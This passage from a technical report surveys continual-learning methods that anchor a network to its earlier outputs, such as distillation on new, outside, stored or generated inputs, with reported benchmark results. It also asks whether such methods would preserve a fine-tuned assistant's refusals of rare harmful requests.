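TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the distance is 0.2 and the network changes its answer on 3% of new inputs, it changes its answer on at most 23% of old inputs.

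This is a weak answer to Li and Hoiem's question. Like the bound in the previous section, it gives no useful limit when the inputs do not overlap, as with photographs and handwritten digits. Photographs of birds also overlap very little with ImageNet as a whole, yet anchoring on them worked fairly well. Success in such cases must come from features that different images share inside the network, which an inequality about inputs does not account for. *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) derives limits that depend partly on how well the old model already does on the new task, and these are tighter when the tasks are similar. In language models, *RL's Razor* (2025), discussed in a later section, found an empirical link between divergence on the new task's inputs and forgetting elsewhere.

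Rannen Triki and colleagues addressed this problem by keeping a compact record of which features the old task used. When a task ends, while its data are still available, the developer trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the main network's features into a short code and then reconstructs them. The training rewards reconstructions that are accurate and that still let the old output layer classify correctly, so the code retains mainly what the old task needs.

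The developer then freezes the autoencoder and discards the old data. While the main network learns the next task, an additional penalty discourages changes in the codes of the new images. Features that the code leaves out can change more freely. The developer still computes this penalty on new images only, so the method constrains more at each anchor without adding anchors. If the new images never activate a feature that the old task relied on, the penalty does little to preserve that feature.

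*In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) reports that in earlier comparisons the autoencoders improved only marginally on Learning without Forgetting with networks like AlexNet. Oren and Wolf got poor results when they tried combining the autoencoders with ResNets, a more modern design.

### Long sequences of tasks

Li and Hoiem mostly tested adding a single new task. When they added several in succession, they used the latest network to recompute the recorded outputs before each new task. Each new set of outputs therefore came from a network that only approximately matched the previous set, and performance on the old tasks fell behind joint training as more tasks were added. Small errors can accumulate quickly. If each update changed a random 3% of answers, only about 54% would go through twenty updates unchanged.

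Later papers often used the method as a weak baseline, and it gained a reputation for failing on long sequences of tasks. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, for instance, judged it uncompetitive with newer techniques in *A continual learning survey* (2019). Oren and Wolf reproduced the failure and traced most of it to one detail of the network. They split CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, into ten tasks, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, into forty. The table gives the final average accuracy, then the average number of points lost on earlier tasks since the network learned them. All the tests were task-incremental.

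| Version | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-like network with dropout | 28.1% (lost 52.9) | 25.0% (lost 50.5) |
| Same network without dropout | 67.0% (lost 2.9) | 66.9% (lost 2.8) |
| Wide ResNet | 71.2% (lost 2.9) | 72.6% (lost 4.5) |
| Wide ResNet with altered images | 83.7% (lost 0.6) | 78.6% (lost 2.1) |
| Joint training of the last version | 89.9% | 86.7% |

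Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which usually helps the network generalise. Here it also made the distillation penalty act on a different random part of the network each time, regardless of which parts mattered for older tasks. Removing dropout eliminated nearly all the forgetting.

The images were altered with random flips, small shifts and changes of colour. Oren and Wolf suggest that these changes narrow the gap between the input distributions of different tasks, in effect widening the anchors' coverage. That effect can explain only part of the benefit. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 12.5 points while forgetting fell by only 2.3, and joint training also gained 9.7 points from the same alterations. Most of the improvement probably came from learning each task better in the first place.

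With these changes, Learning without Forgetting beat all the rival methods Oren and Wolf tested. Newer results also show that models trained with it can forget very little in task-incremental tests. In *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), a ResNet using the method lost less than half a point on average over ten or twenty CIFAR-100 tasks.

In all these sequences, however, the old and new tasks came from the same image collection. Oren and Wolf note that when inputs are very dissimilar, the penalty no longer ensures that the network succeeds on earlier tasks. In *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made CIFAR-100 tasks less alike by grouping similar classes together within each task. Networks trained with Learning without Forgetting then forgot considerably more than they did with alphabetical or random groupings.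 De Lange and colleagues had found that task order made little difference, but they reordered the same tasks without changing what each one contained.

Factors other than similarity also matter. In *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026), the method lost 11 points on average over ten digit-recognition tasks that each scrambled the pixels differently, but only 2 points over five separate image datasets. The shorter sequence may have helped.

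### Old classes against new ones

The method does far worse in class-incremental tests than in task-incremental ones. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in two batches, and its task-incremental accuracy on the first batch fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%. In *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), which also used CIFAR-10, class-incremental accuracy on the first batch ended at 3%. The two experiments used different networks, but *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) found a similar gap with one version of the method, which scored between 61% and 93% on task-incremental benchmarks and between 16% and 43% on class-incremental ones.

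The form of the penalty helps explain this. In the earlier example, a network that has learned pianos and guitars is now learning saxophones and violins. Every training image shows a saxophone or a violin, so training raises the scores of those two classes. The penalty depends only on how the network divides its probability between piano and guitar, so it does not counteract this increase. The network can keep its 90/10 split between guitar and piano for a picture of a guitar and still label the picture "violin".

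A language model's penalty doesn't have this particular gap, because it covers the whole vocabulary at once. But the example shows that a developer can preserve every measured output and still change the model's final answer.

### Methods without stored images in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have narrowed the gap considerably. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve methods that keep no old images, using class-incremental tests on networks trained from scratch. After learning CIFAR-100 in ten batches, Learning without Forgetting reached 31.9% accuracy. Four methods published in 2024 reached between 43.5% and 46.8%, and the best three from 2025 and 2026, including the paper's own, reached 50% to 51%. With twenty batches, Learning without Forgetting fell to 17.6% and the best methods to about 41%.

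Many of these methods store a summary of each old class, such as the average of its feature vectors. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) describes how these summaries become out of date as the network learns new classes, because the training also changes the features of old images. The developer cannot recompute the summaries without the old images.

During training, Zhu and colleagues penalise changes to the features of new images, mainly in the directions that the old output layer uses to distinguish old classes. Afterwards, they pass the new images through both the old and the updated network and fit a simple formula for how the features moved. They apply this formula to the stored average and spread of each old class and generate artificial feature vectors from the results. They then retrain the output layer on these vectors and the real features of new images.

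Both stages assume that what happens on new images predicts well what happens on old ones. This evidently holds to a useful degree within CIFAR-100. Removing the correction for feature movement lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Removing the main penalty lowered it by 9.9 points, but the method still reached 41.4%, well above Learning without Forgetting. Much of the progress since 2016 therefore probably comes from the stored summaries and the retrained output layer, so these methods do not entirely avoid using old data.

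*No Forgetting Learning* (Vahedifar and Zhang, 2025) stays closer to the original method. It keeps the warm-up, then freezes the new output layer while the shared layers adapt under distillation, and finally trains everything together with two sets of recorded outputs. A stronger version adds an autoencoder, much as Rannen Triki and colleagues did. In class-incremental tests on all of ImageNet, split into ten batches, this version reached 38.4%, compared with 11.2% for Learning without Forgetting. The best method that stored old images kept 20,000 of them and reached 40.2%.

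The comparison may understate how well Learning without Forgetting can perform. Vahedifar and Zhang's implementation lost an average of 59 points on earlier tasks even in the task-incremental version of this test, whereas Oren and Wolf had reduced such losses to almost nothing on smaller datasets. ImageNet is harder, but differences in network design and training could explain some of the gap.

Starting from a broadly trained network helps a great deal. Vahedifar and Zhang also adapted their method to a large image model pretrained on about 21,000 ImageNet categories. They restricted each update to a few directions in weight space and added a penalty on changes to important weights. In class-incremental tests, this version reached 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the classes split into ten batches, and lost only 1.9 points on earlier classes. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that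 other classifiers tend to get wrong, it reached 59.1% after twenty batches and lost 6.9 points.

These conditions are closer to those of a language model, but distillation still depends on similar inputs. Vahedifar and Zhang warn that the recorded outputs become less reliable when successive tasks come from substantially different distributions, which they consider an inherent limitation of any distillation-based continual-learning method.

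## Anchoring on unrelated data collected elsewhere

If the new task's inputs differ too much from the old ones, the developer can collect other inputs to use as anchors. For image classifiers, these are usually photographs from the web or a public collection. Developers hope that varied photographs will activate more of the features that the old classes depend on. *Annotation-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) defends the practice, arguing that continual learning forbids access only to past tasks' data and that using outside images is no different in principle from the pretraining most methods already rely on.

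### Learning from outside images alone

In *Class-incremental Learning via Deep Model Consolidation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) kept the old network unchanged and trained a second network on the new classes only. They then trained a third network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the outputs of both, using only unlabelled outside images.

The third network learned to match raw scores, which a classifier produces before converting them into probabilities. Two separately trained networks may give scores on different scales, so Zhang and colleagues first subtracted each network's average score for the image. Suppose the old network gives piano 9 and guitar 7, and the new one gives saxophone 3 and violin 1. After the subtraction, the four targets are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which do not bias the third network toward the older instruments.

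This is a harder test of outside images than a distillation penalty would be, because the third network starts with none of the old behaviour, while a model under a penalty starts with all of it. The method still beat Learning without Forgetting in class-incremental tests on CIFAR-100, whether the classes arrived 5, 10, 20 or 50 at a time. The outside images were about 1.08 million small ImageNet pictures, from which the researchers had removed CIFAR-100's classes. With 10, 20 or 50 classes at a time, random samples of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 of these pictures were enough to beat Learning without Forgetting.

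The results depended heavily on the kind of image. Collections of textures and scenes also beat Learning without Forgetting, but photographs of house numbers were not competitive. Handwritten digits gave an accuracy of about 2%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. In Li and Hoiem's experiment, anchoring on digits had still prevented over a quarter of the loss, probably because their network started from its old weights.

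### Choosing images from a large stream

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild*, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to find the outside images that most resemble the old classes. The old network's confidence is an unreliable measure of resemblance, because neural networks are often very confident about images unlike anything they have learned. Selecting the images that the network assigns to an old class with high probability might therefore include a teapot classified as a wolf with 98% probability.

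Lee and colleagues therefore calibrated the confidence first. When they trained a network on a new batch of classes, they also gave it images from outside that batch and trained it to assign those images equal probability across its classes. The main network learned to do the same through distillation. High confidence was then better evidence that an image resembled an old class.

Suppose a network has learned ten CIFAR-100 classes and is about to learn ten more. The developer has 5,000 labelled images of the new classes and 2,000 stored images of the old ones, so the procedure collects an equal number of outside images, 7,000. It picks 4,900 of these at random. To choose the other 2,100, it runs the old network on up to a million images from the stream and keeps the 210 that the network assigns most confidently to each old class. The developer discards all 7,000 outside images after training.

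The streams were two image collections, one of 80 million images and one of 14 million, again without the classes the networks had to learn. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 learned ten classes at a time. Accuracy is the average over all stages after the first, and forgetting is the average number of points lost on earlier classes.

| Outside images | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| none | 65.0% | 12.1 |
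| all random | 67.6% | 9.0 |
| all chosen by confidence | 66.0% | 7.8 |
| 30% by confidence, 70% random | 68.1% | 7.7 |

Random images alone produced most of the gain in accuracy. Choosing images by confidence reduced forgetting more but seems to have made the new classes harder to learn. The mixture's half-point lead over random images is smaller than the roughly one-point variation between runs. On ImageNet classes learned five at a time, the mixture raised accuracy from 50.0% to 55.2% and cut forgetting from 16.8 points to 9.6.

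Lee and colleagues also grouped the outside images by how far their categories were from the old classes in ImageNet's hierarchy of concepts. Closer images helped more, but even the most distant group was better than using no outside images.

These gains depended on what the network was trained to match. The full method had three teachers: the old network, a network trained only on the new classes, and a combination of the two. When the old network was the only teacher, as in an ordinary distillation penalty, accuracy with the same outside images was 62.9%, lower than the 65.0% the method reached without any. Learning without Forgetting, whose penalty does not preserve distinctions between batches, gained 1.7 points of accuracy from outside images, but its forgetting did not fall.

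### Adding outside images to the new task's own

Both of these studies combined outside images with extra teachers, and Lee and colleagues also stored old images. Zhuo and colleagues used outside images without extra teachers or stored images, so their experiments show more directly what the anchors contribute. They trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, introducing its ten classes two at a time. The penalty compared all ten outputs of the current and previous versions of the network, including outputs for classes it had not yet learned. The outside images came from Caltech256, a collection of 30,607 photographs in 256 categories.

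| Anchor inputs | Class-incremental accuracy | Task-incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (plain fine-tuning) | 19.62% | 61.02% |
| new-task images | 20.71% | 94.68% |
| Caltech256 | 25.93% | 74.27% |
| both | 60.88% | 96.39% |
| both, with selection | 67.33% | 96.13% |
| joint training on all classes | 92.20% | 98.31% |

In the class-incremental test, new-task anchors raised accuracy by about 1 point over plain fine-tuning and Caltech256 anchors by about 6, but the two together raised it by 41. Zhuo and colleagues say Caltech256 did poorly alone because it contains no information about the past tasks. That can't be the full explanation, because the new task's images contain none either.

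The selection in the fifth row differs from Lee and colleagues' method. At each training step, the program takes equal numbers of new-task and outside images and computes how much the two versions of the network disagree on each. It applies the penalty only to the half with the largest disagreements. Zhuo and colleagues reason that images on which the two versions already agree do little to stop the network from changing and may make it generalise worse.

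They then varied the outside collection, keeping the selection rule throughout:

| Outside images | Number | Class-incremental accuracy | Task-incremental accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers | 8,000 | 31.35% | 96.13% |
| scenes without salient objects | 8,000 | 49.07% | 96.22% |
| scenes with salient objects | 8,000 | 67.54% | 96.57% |
| Caltech256 | 8,000 | 66.35% | 96.16% |
| Caltech256 | 500 | 38.06% | 96.17% |
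| Caltech256 | 5,000 | 65.28% | 96.53% |
| Caltech256 | 30,607 | 67.33% | 96.13% |

Five hundred varied photographs worked better than 8,000 photographs of flowers. This fits the linear example earlier in the report, where the number of anchors mattered less than the number of different directions they covered. Adding images helped a lot up to 5,000, but going from 5,000 to all 30,607 raised accuracy by only 2 points and left it 25 points below joint training. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from the difference between the outside images and the old ones, so more outside images will not close it.

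The benefit also shrank as the number of tasks grew. On CIFAR-100, with selected anchors from both sources, class-incremental accuracy was 42.9% after five batches, 29.8% after ten and 21.2% after twenty. Joint training reached about 70%.

### Coverage or confusion between batches?

With new-task anchors alone, the network kept most of what it needed to recognise the old classes. The task-incremental column shows that it chose correctly between the two classes of a pair 94.68% of the time when it was told which pair to consider. This does not support the explanation that the network forgets its old classes because new-task anchors cover too little, and that varied photographs help by covering more.

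A network that picks the right class out of ten has also picked the right one within its pair. Subtracting the first column of results from the second therefore gives the share of pictures that the network got right within the pair but wrong overall. This share was 74% with new-task anchors, 35.5% with both kinds and 28.8% with selection. Across these three rows, errors within pairs fell only from 5.3% to about 4%, so nearly all the benefit of adding outside images came from less confusion between pairs. Similarly, scores for the collections in the second table differed by up to 36 points on the class-incremental test but by less than half a point on the task-incremental one.

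The penalty could reduce this confusion by teaching the network when not to give the new answers. On a picture from the new task, the label pushes the new class's output up while the penalty holds it near its earlier value, and the label usually has the stronger effect. An outside photograph has no label to oppose the penalty, so the network learns not to answer "truck" for every picture. This is still a matter of coverage, because the outside images cover cases where the new answers are wrong. It can't be the full explanation, though, because the network got the same kind of training with Caltech256 anchors alone and still lost 48 points of accuracy between the two tests.

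Unrelated images can help with continual learning even without a distillation penalty on them. In *Effects of Auxiliary Knowledge on Continual Learning*, Bellitto, Pennisi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on labelled images of unrelated classes, which stood in for classes it would learn later. They argue that without these stand-ins, the network learns to keep its unused outputs low, and its error jumps when a new task begins to use them. Their base method also replays stored images from earlier tasks. With 200 stored images, adding the unrelated classes raised class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.9% to 70.9%, but task-incremental accuracy only from 91.9% to 93.3%. With 5,120 stored images, adding the unrelated classes slightly lowered class-incremental accuracy.

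Another possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature using its average and spread over the images in the current training batch. At test time, the network uses running averages of these figures. If the network has recently trained on only two classes, the running averages suit those classes and distort the features of images from other classes. Zhuo and colleagues mixed outside and new-task images in each batch to avoid this, so some of the improvement might have come from the mixing rather than the penalty. If the run with Caltech256 anchors alone used the same mixing, then mixing alone must have little effect, because that run reached only 25.93%.

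### How unrelated the outside images were

Zhuo and colleagues did not restrict the classes in the outside images. Caltech256 includes aeroplanes, horses and frogs, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so some of its photographs were close substitutes for the old data. The scenes with salient objects may have included close substitutes too. Lee and colleagues removed overlapping classes and still found a benefit.

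Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of overlap in object detection, where the network must find and name every object in a picture. Their detector learned ten kinds of object and then ten more. The outside pictures all contained objects of other kinds, but many also showed some of the twenty. With these pictures, the detector scored 68.3 on the standard measure, compared with 74.7 for joint training. When the researchers removed every picture showing any of the twenty, the score fell to 63.8, still above the 62.0 of an earlier distillation method. Some of the fall could be due to having fewer pictures, since cutting the original collection to an eighth of its size lowered the score by 3.6 points.

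Accidental overlap of this kind could help the heater company. A large collection of outside prompts might happen to include a few requests to hide a danger from an inspector, perhaps about a building or a medicine. Zhuo and colleagues' selection rule would give these prompts more weight than a plain average does, but only once the update had begun to change the model's answers to them. The rule would not help if the collection contained no similar requests.

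### Where outside images made things worse

Zhuo and colleagues also tested TinyImageNet, in ten batches of 20 classes. With new-task anchors, the network reached 19.16% in the class-incremental test. Adding Caltech256 lowered this to 14.84%, and selection raised it only to 18.75%. Caltech256 anchors alone gave 7.91%, the same as plain fine-tuning.

Zhuo and colleagues say that performance depends on the auxiliary dataset, but none of those they tried raised accuracy on TinyImageNet. With selection, accuracy was between 18.0% and 18.8% for flowers, both kinds of scene and every size of Caltech256 sample. If coverage were the main obstacle, the varied collections should have done clearly better than the flowers. The number of classes in each batch doesn't explain the failure either, because CIFAR-100 in five batches also has 20 classes per batch, and using outside images with selection raised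 accuracy there from 30.4% to 42.9%.

Irrelevant images are not always harmful. *Technical Report for the 5th CLVision Challenge at CVPR* (Moraiti and Karypidis, 2025) describes a competition entry in which a network received 50 small batches of labelled images, each with twice as many unlabelled ones. In the first version of the test, the unlabelled images showed only the classes in the current batch. The second added other classes that the network had to learn, and the third also included 30 classes that it never had to learn. The entry's final scores on the three versions were 17.5%, 22.4% and 23.6%, while a baseline that applied Learning without Forgetting to the unlabelled images scored between 8% and 11%. The entry also penalised changes in internal features and guessed labels for some of the unlabelled images, so distillation was responsible for only part of the improvement. It came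 fourth, and the second-placed entry, *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation and Dynamic Self-Supervised Learning for Continual Learning* (2025), also used unlabelled outside data instead of stored images.

### When the classes stay the same

Tests in which every task uses the same set of answers give a better idea of what outside anchors preserve, because confusion between batches cannot arise. In one of Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, a small network learned to read handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits turned to a different angle. Plain fine-tuning reached 67.7%, new-task anchors 80.5%, and Caltech256 photographs alone, converted to grey, 80.7%. Photographs of everyday objects thus protected digit reading as well as digits did, although digits had failed completely as a substitute for photographs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that a photograph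 activates nearly all the input pixels, while a digit leaves most of them blank.

Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, tested anchors on a skill whose inputs the network had never seen. They used the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and split the images into sets with different members of each category, so the "fish" might be sharks in one set and trout in another. Three teachers all trained on set 0, and each also trained on one further set. A student network learned from them in turn, using only images from set 0 and outside images that no teacher had trained on.

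The student acquired some of the teachers' ability on the sets it was not trained on. Without outside images, its average accuracy over the four sets was 61.9%. It rose to 71.4% with outside images from the same 20 categories and to 67.0% with photographs of birds. With handwritten digits it was 59.8%, but those runs varied so widely that the small decrease may be due to chance.

The student then lost much of what it had learned from the first teacher as it learned from the second and third. Michel and colleagues therefore added a distillation penalty against the student's own previous version. With outside images from the same categories, final accuracy on set 1, which only the first teacher had learned, was 48.6% without the penalty, 61.2% with the penalty on all the student's images, and 70.7% with the penalty on the outside images only. The student never saw a picture from set 1, so this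 is a clear case of spillover. However, accuracy on the last teacher's set fell from 84.8% to 73.7%. The penalty raised accuracy on set 1 by only 10 points when the outside images were birds, and by less than 2 when they were digits.

The choice of anchors seems to matter less for a model that has already learned from very broad data. In *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on eleven image-recognition tasks in turn. Before this training, CLIP could classify pictures by comparing them with the names of the possible classes. The researchers anchored it to its original version and measured how well it still did on tasks it had not yet trained on.

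| Anchor images | Accuracy on tasks not yet trained | Accuracy on all tasks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.6% | 77.3% |
| current task | 56.7% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet | 56.8% | 83.0% |
| captioned web images | 57.2% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.2% | 80.7% |
| flowers | 54.7% | 80.8% |

Each of these collections preserved most of what the best one preserved. Flower images, which had been poor anchors for Zhuo and colleagues' network, raised accuracy by 10 points on tasks the model had not yet been trained on, and the most varied collections raised it by about 12. The texts didn't need to be related to the pictures either. Zheng and colleagues normally compared each anchor image with a thousand ImageNet class names, and when they replaced the names with a thousand random sentences, accuracy on these tasks rose from 56.8% to 58.7%. Comparing each picture with so many texts constrains the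 model in many ways at once, which may be one reason the choice of pictures made so little difference.

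## Anchoring on stored or generated inputs

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap in their results to the difference between the outside images and the old ones. A developer who is allowed to keep even a small part of the old data can avoid that difference by using stored examples as anchors.

### Matching old outputs on a small memory

Wen, Cao and Huang (2018), in *Few-Shot Self Reminder to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting*, stored a few images from each task and the raw scores the network gave them after learning that task. During later tasks, a penalty on the squared difference between current and recorded scores kept the network close to its old behaviour. The developer can discard the old network because the recorded scores replace it.

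The first test used handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. With ten stored images per class, the method beat a well-known penalty on weight changes while using a fifth of the memory. Even one image per class gave noticeably better accuracy than training without protection. The stored images also preserved the network's scores on first-task digits outside the memory.

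Wen and colleagues matched raw scores because comparing probabilities gives almost no weight to unlikely answers. If an answer's probability falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%, its term in the KL divergence is only about 0.0005 nats, although its raw score has dropped by about 4.6 relative to the leading answer. Matching raw scores worked better than distillation at every memory size they tried, and the advantage was larger with small memories. Matching raw scores also avoids the problem, described earlier, that an anchor constrains the model less when the reference model is almost certain. For a stored refusal, the penalty for a given shift in the log-odds is the same whether the original model refused with 60% or 99.9% probability.

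Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, developed a similar method for data that do not arrive in clearly separated tasks. Their Dark Experience Replay fills a memory of fixed size by reservoir sampling. If the memory has room for 500 images, the program stores the first 500. After that, it stores the nth image with probability 500/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored image. At any point, every image seen so far is equally likely to be in the memory.

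The program records each image's scores when it stores the image, often in the middle of training, so the targets come from many past versions of the network. This did not harm accuracy in these tests, but it could matter more for the heater company. If the assistant had already become less likely to refuse by the time the program stored a prompt, the penalty would preserve the weakened response. The company could avoid this by recording all the targets from the carefully tested version.

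A variant called DER++ also trains on the stored images' correct labels. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the model learns two classes at a time. The first three columns of results are class-incremental.

| Stored images | Labels only | Old scores only | DER++ (both) | DER++, task-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.79% | 61.93% | 64.88% | 91.92% |
| 500 | 57.74% | 70.51% | 72.70% | 93.88% |
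| 5,120 | 82.47% | 83.81% | 85.24% | 96.12% |

Using old scores instead of labels added 17 points with 200 stored images, but only about 1 point with 5,120. Even with 5,120 images, DER++ was still 7 points below joint training in the class-incremental test. Zhuo and colleagues' best result on this benchmark, without any stored images, falls between those of DER++ with 200 and 500.

As with outside images, most of the gain came from less confusion between batches. When DER++ stored 5,120 images instead of 200, the share of pictures it got right within a pair but wrong overall fell from 27% to 11%, while errors within pairs fell from 8% to 4%.

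A small memory helps much less when there are more classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DER++ reached 19.38% accuracy with 500 stored images, about what Zhuo and colleagues got with new-task anchors alone. With 5,120 images it reached 39.02%, compared with 59.99% for joint training.

### Which examples to keep

A rare case can serve as an anchor only if the selection rule keeps it. Reservoir sampling is equally likely to keep any prompt, whether rare or common. If one office prompt in 10,000 asks the assistant to conceal a danger, a memory of 500 prompts has about a 5% chance of containing such a request.

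Wen and colleagues instead store the same number of images from every class, chosen at random within each class. If the heater company labelled requests to conceal a danger as a separate class, the memory would hold as many of them as meeting summaries, however rare they were. But if the company filed them under "editing", a random choice among editing requests would probably miss them. The rule therefore protects only rare cases that the developer has already recognised as a category.

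Some rules are designed to select typical examples. One that Wen and colleagues tested picks the images closest to the class average. It worked best with one image per class but became less effective than random choice as the memory grew. Another prioritises images that produced small weight changes early in training, on the theory that representative images are easier to learn than "corner cases". It beat random choice only when the memory was small. Both rules would tend to discard a rare request.

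Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, do the opposite and keep the hardest examples. For a question with two answers, they score each example by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to one of the answers, and store the highest-scoring ones. These lie near the decision boundary, where a small change in the network can reverse the answer. In the earlier analysis of small updates, p(1 − p) also determined how strongly an anchor constrains the weights.

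On a sequence of six CIFAR tasks with ten stored examples per task, this rule averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 45% for random choice. Careful selection mattered less with larger memories. With 200 examples of scrambled digits, the rule scored 94.9% and random choice scored 94.6%.

The rule depends only on the network's confidence, not on how rare or important an example is. A request that the assistant refuses with 99.9% probability scores about 0.001, while one refused with 60% probability scores 0.24. The developer would therefore keep a rare borderline request and discard a rare request that the tested version refused firmly. This may do no harm if the firm refusal depends on the same boundary that the borderline examples preserve. If it depends on something else, nothing in the memory protects it. Pan and colleagues advise against using such methods on mission-critical problems until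 they have theoretical guarantees.

### Anchors built to predict forgetting

A developer can also construct anchors. Chaudhry, Gordo and colleagues (2020), in *Using Hindsight to Anchor Past Knowledge in Continual Learning*, note that a small memory does not guarantee how a network will behave on inputs outside it. They add one artificial anchor per class per task, meant to be the input on which later training would most damage the network's performance.

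Because the later tasks are unknown, the method uses earlier ones in their place. The program briefly trains a temporary copy of the network on stored examples from past tasks. It then starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase

(copy's loss − current network's loss) − γ · (distance from the average example)²

The first part is large when retraining on past tasks makes the network forget how to classify the image. The second part, weighted by γ, keeps the image's internal features close to the task's average.

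With one stored image per class, the artificial anchors raised task-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.2% to 60.4%. Using the same extra memory for a second real image per class raised it to 58.6%. When the researchers gave the program access to the actual future tasks, accuracy was 61.1%, so relying on past tasks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

Buzzega and colleagues later found no such advantage. In their class-incremental test on CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, these anchors reached 32.36% accuracy, compared with 44.79% for replaying stored images with their labels. They argue that the earlier tests trained the network on only a small part of the training data, which favors methods that make good use of few examples.

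The first part of the formula could favour a rare, easily damaged behaviour, but only if retraining on past tasks damaged it. If none of the heater company's past updates involved anything like hiding a defect, the simulation would not show that a future update might. The second part penalises unusual inputs. With only one anchor per class, the formula would probably favour a more typical input over a rare request in a broad class.

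### From random patterns to synthetic images

A developer who cannot keep any old data has to generate the anchors. In 1995, Robins tested a method called pseudorehearsal, in which he fed random patterns to a trained network, recorded the outputs and mixed these pairs with the new training examples. This is much less promising for photographs, because random pixels look like static, and a network's outputs on static may have little relation to its outputs on photographs.

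Later methods use the old network to make more realistic images. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, train a temporary image generator against a frozen copy of the old network. The generator's loss favours images that have smooth colours, that the old network classifies confidently, and that are spread evenly over the old classes. The old network's batch-normalisation layers store the mean and variance of its internal features on the real training images, and the loss also favours generated images that match these statistics.

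Simply adding such images to the distillation penalty barely helped. The table shows class-incremental accuracy after the model has learned all of CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 or 20 batches. DeepInversion is an earlier method for distilling from synthetic images, and Bias Correction is a strong method that replays stored images.

| Method | 5 batches | 10 batches | 20 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 17.0% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
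| the same, with synthetic images | 16.7% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| DeepInversion | 18.8% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Smith and colleagues' method | 43.9% | 33.7% | 20.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting, with 2,000 stored images | 39.4% | 27.4% | 16.6% |
| Bias Correction, with 2,000 stored images | 53.7% | 45.9% | 37.5% |
| joint training | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Zhu and colleagues got 31.9% from Learning without Forgetting with ten batches, so implementations differ a lot. Comparisons within the table are therefore safer than comparisons with other papers.

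Smith and colleagues traced the failure to a shortcut. During training, every picture of an old class is synthetic and every picture of a new class is real, so the network can separate old classes from new ones by learning to tell synthetic pictures from real ones. At test time, pictures of the old classes are also real, and the network labels them as new classes.

Measurements of the network's internal features supported this. After a network learned two batches of ten classes with DeepInversion's penalty, its features for real first-batch images were closer to those for real second-batch images than to those for synthetic first-batch images. According to Smith and colleagues, a network can satisfy the ordinary distillation penalty even after its features have drifted this way.

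The method removes the incentive for the shortcut. The loss on new images compares only the new classes with one another, so the model cannot lower it by recognising that an image is real. A separate penalty on both real and synthetic images discourages changes to the features that the old output layer relies on. Training to separate old classes from new ones uses both kinds of image but adjusts only the last layer.

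With ten batches, restoring the ordinary classification loss cut accuracy from 33.7% to 16.5%. Removing only the real images from the penalty cut it to 15.9%, and removing only the synthetic ones cut it to 12.7%, though the last result varied widely between runs. Using both sources of anchors worked much better than using either alone, as in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments.

Realistic generated images might still leave out rare cases. The generator's loss rewards confident classifications and average features, which favours typical members of each class. If a class includes a few unusual pictures, the generator can meet both criteria without ever producing one like them.

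### Language models that generate their own anchors

A language model can generate anchors without any extra network, because its original training taught it to imitate a large collection of text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) sample texts from the frozen reference model and penalise the KL divergence on them while training the model on new material.

Their simplest test used a model with 2 million weights, which learned four tasks on short numbers, including adding and sorting, one after another. Accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed with ordinary training, but the model forgot nothing when it also trained on examples of those tasks that it had generated itself. In a larger test, a model with 205 million weights trained on general web pages and then on mathematical text. Training on its own samples preserved its earlier performance about as well as training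 on the original web pages did.

Generating anchors from a chat assistant is harder because developers usually train assistants to write replies but not users' requests, so an assistant may be unable to produce realistic prompts. Marek and colleagues say it is unclear how to collect prompts that represent everything the model learned. They instead gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open assistant, only the marker that opens a text. The model produced what looked like ordinary training documents, including a report of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

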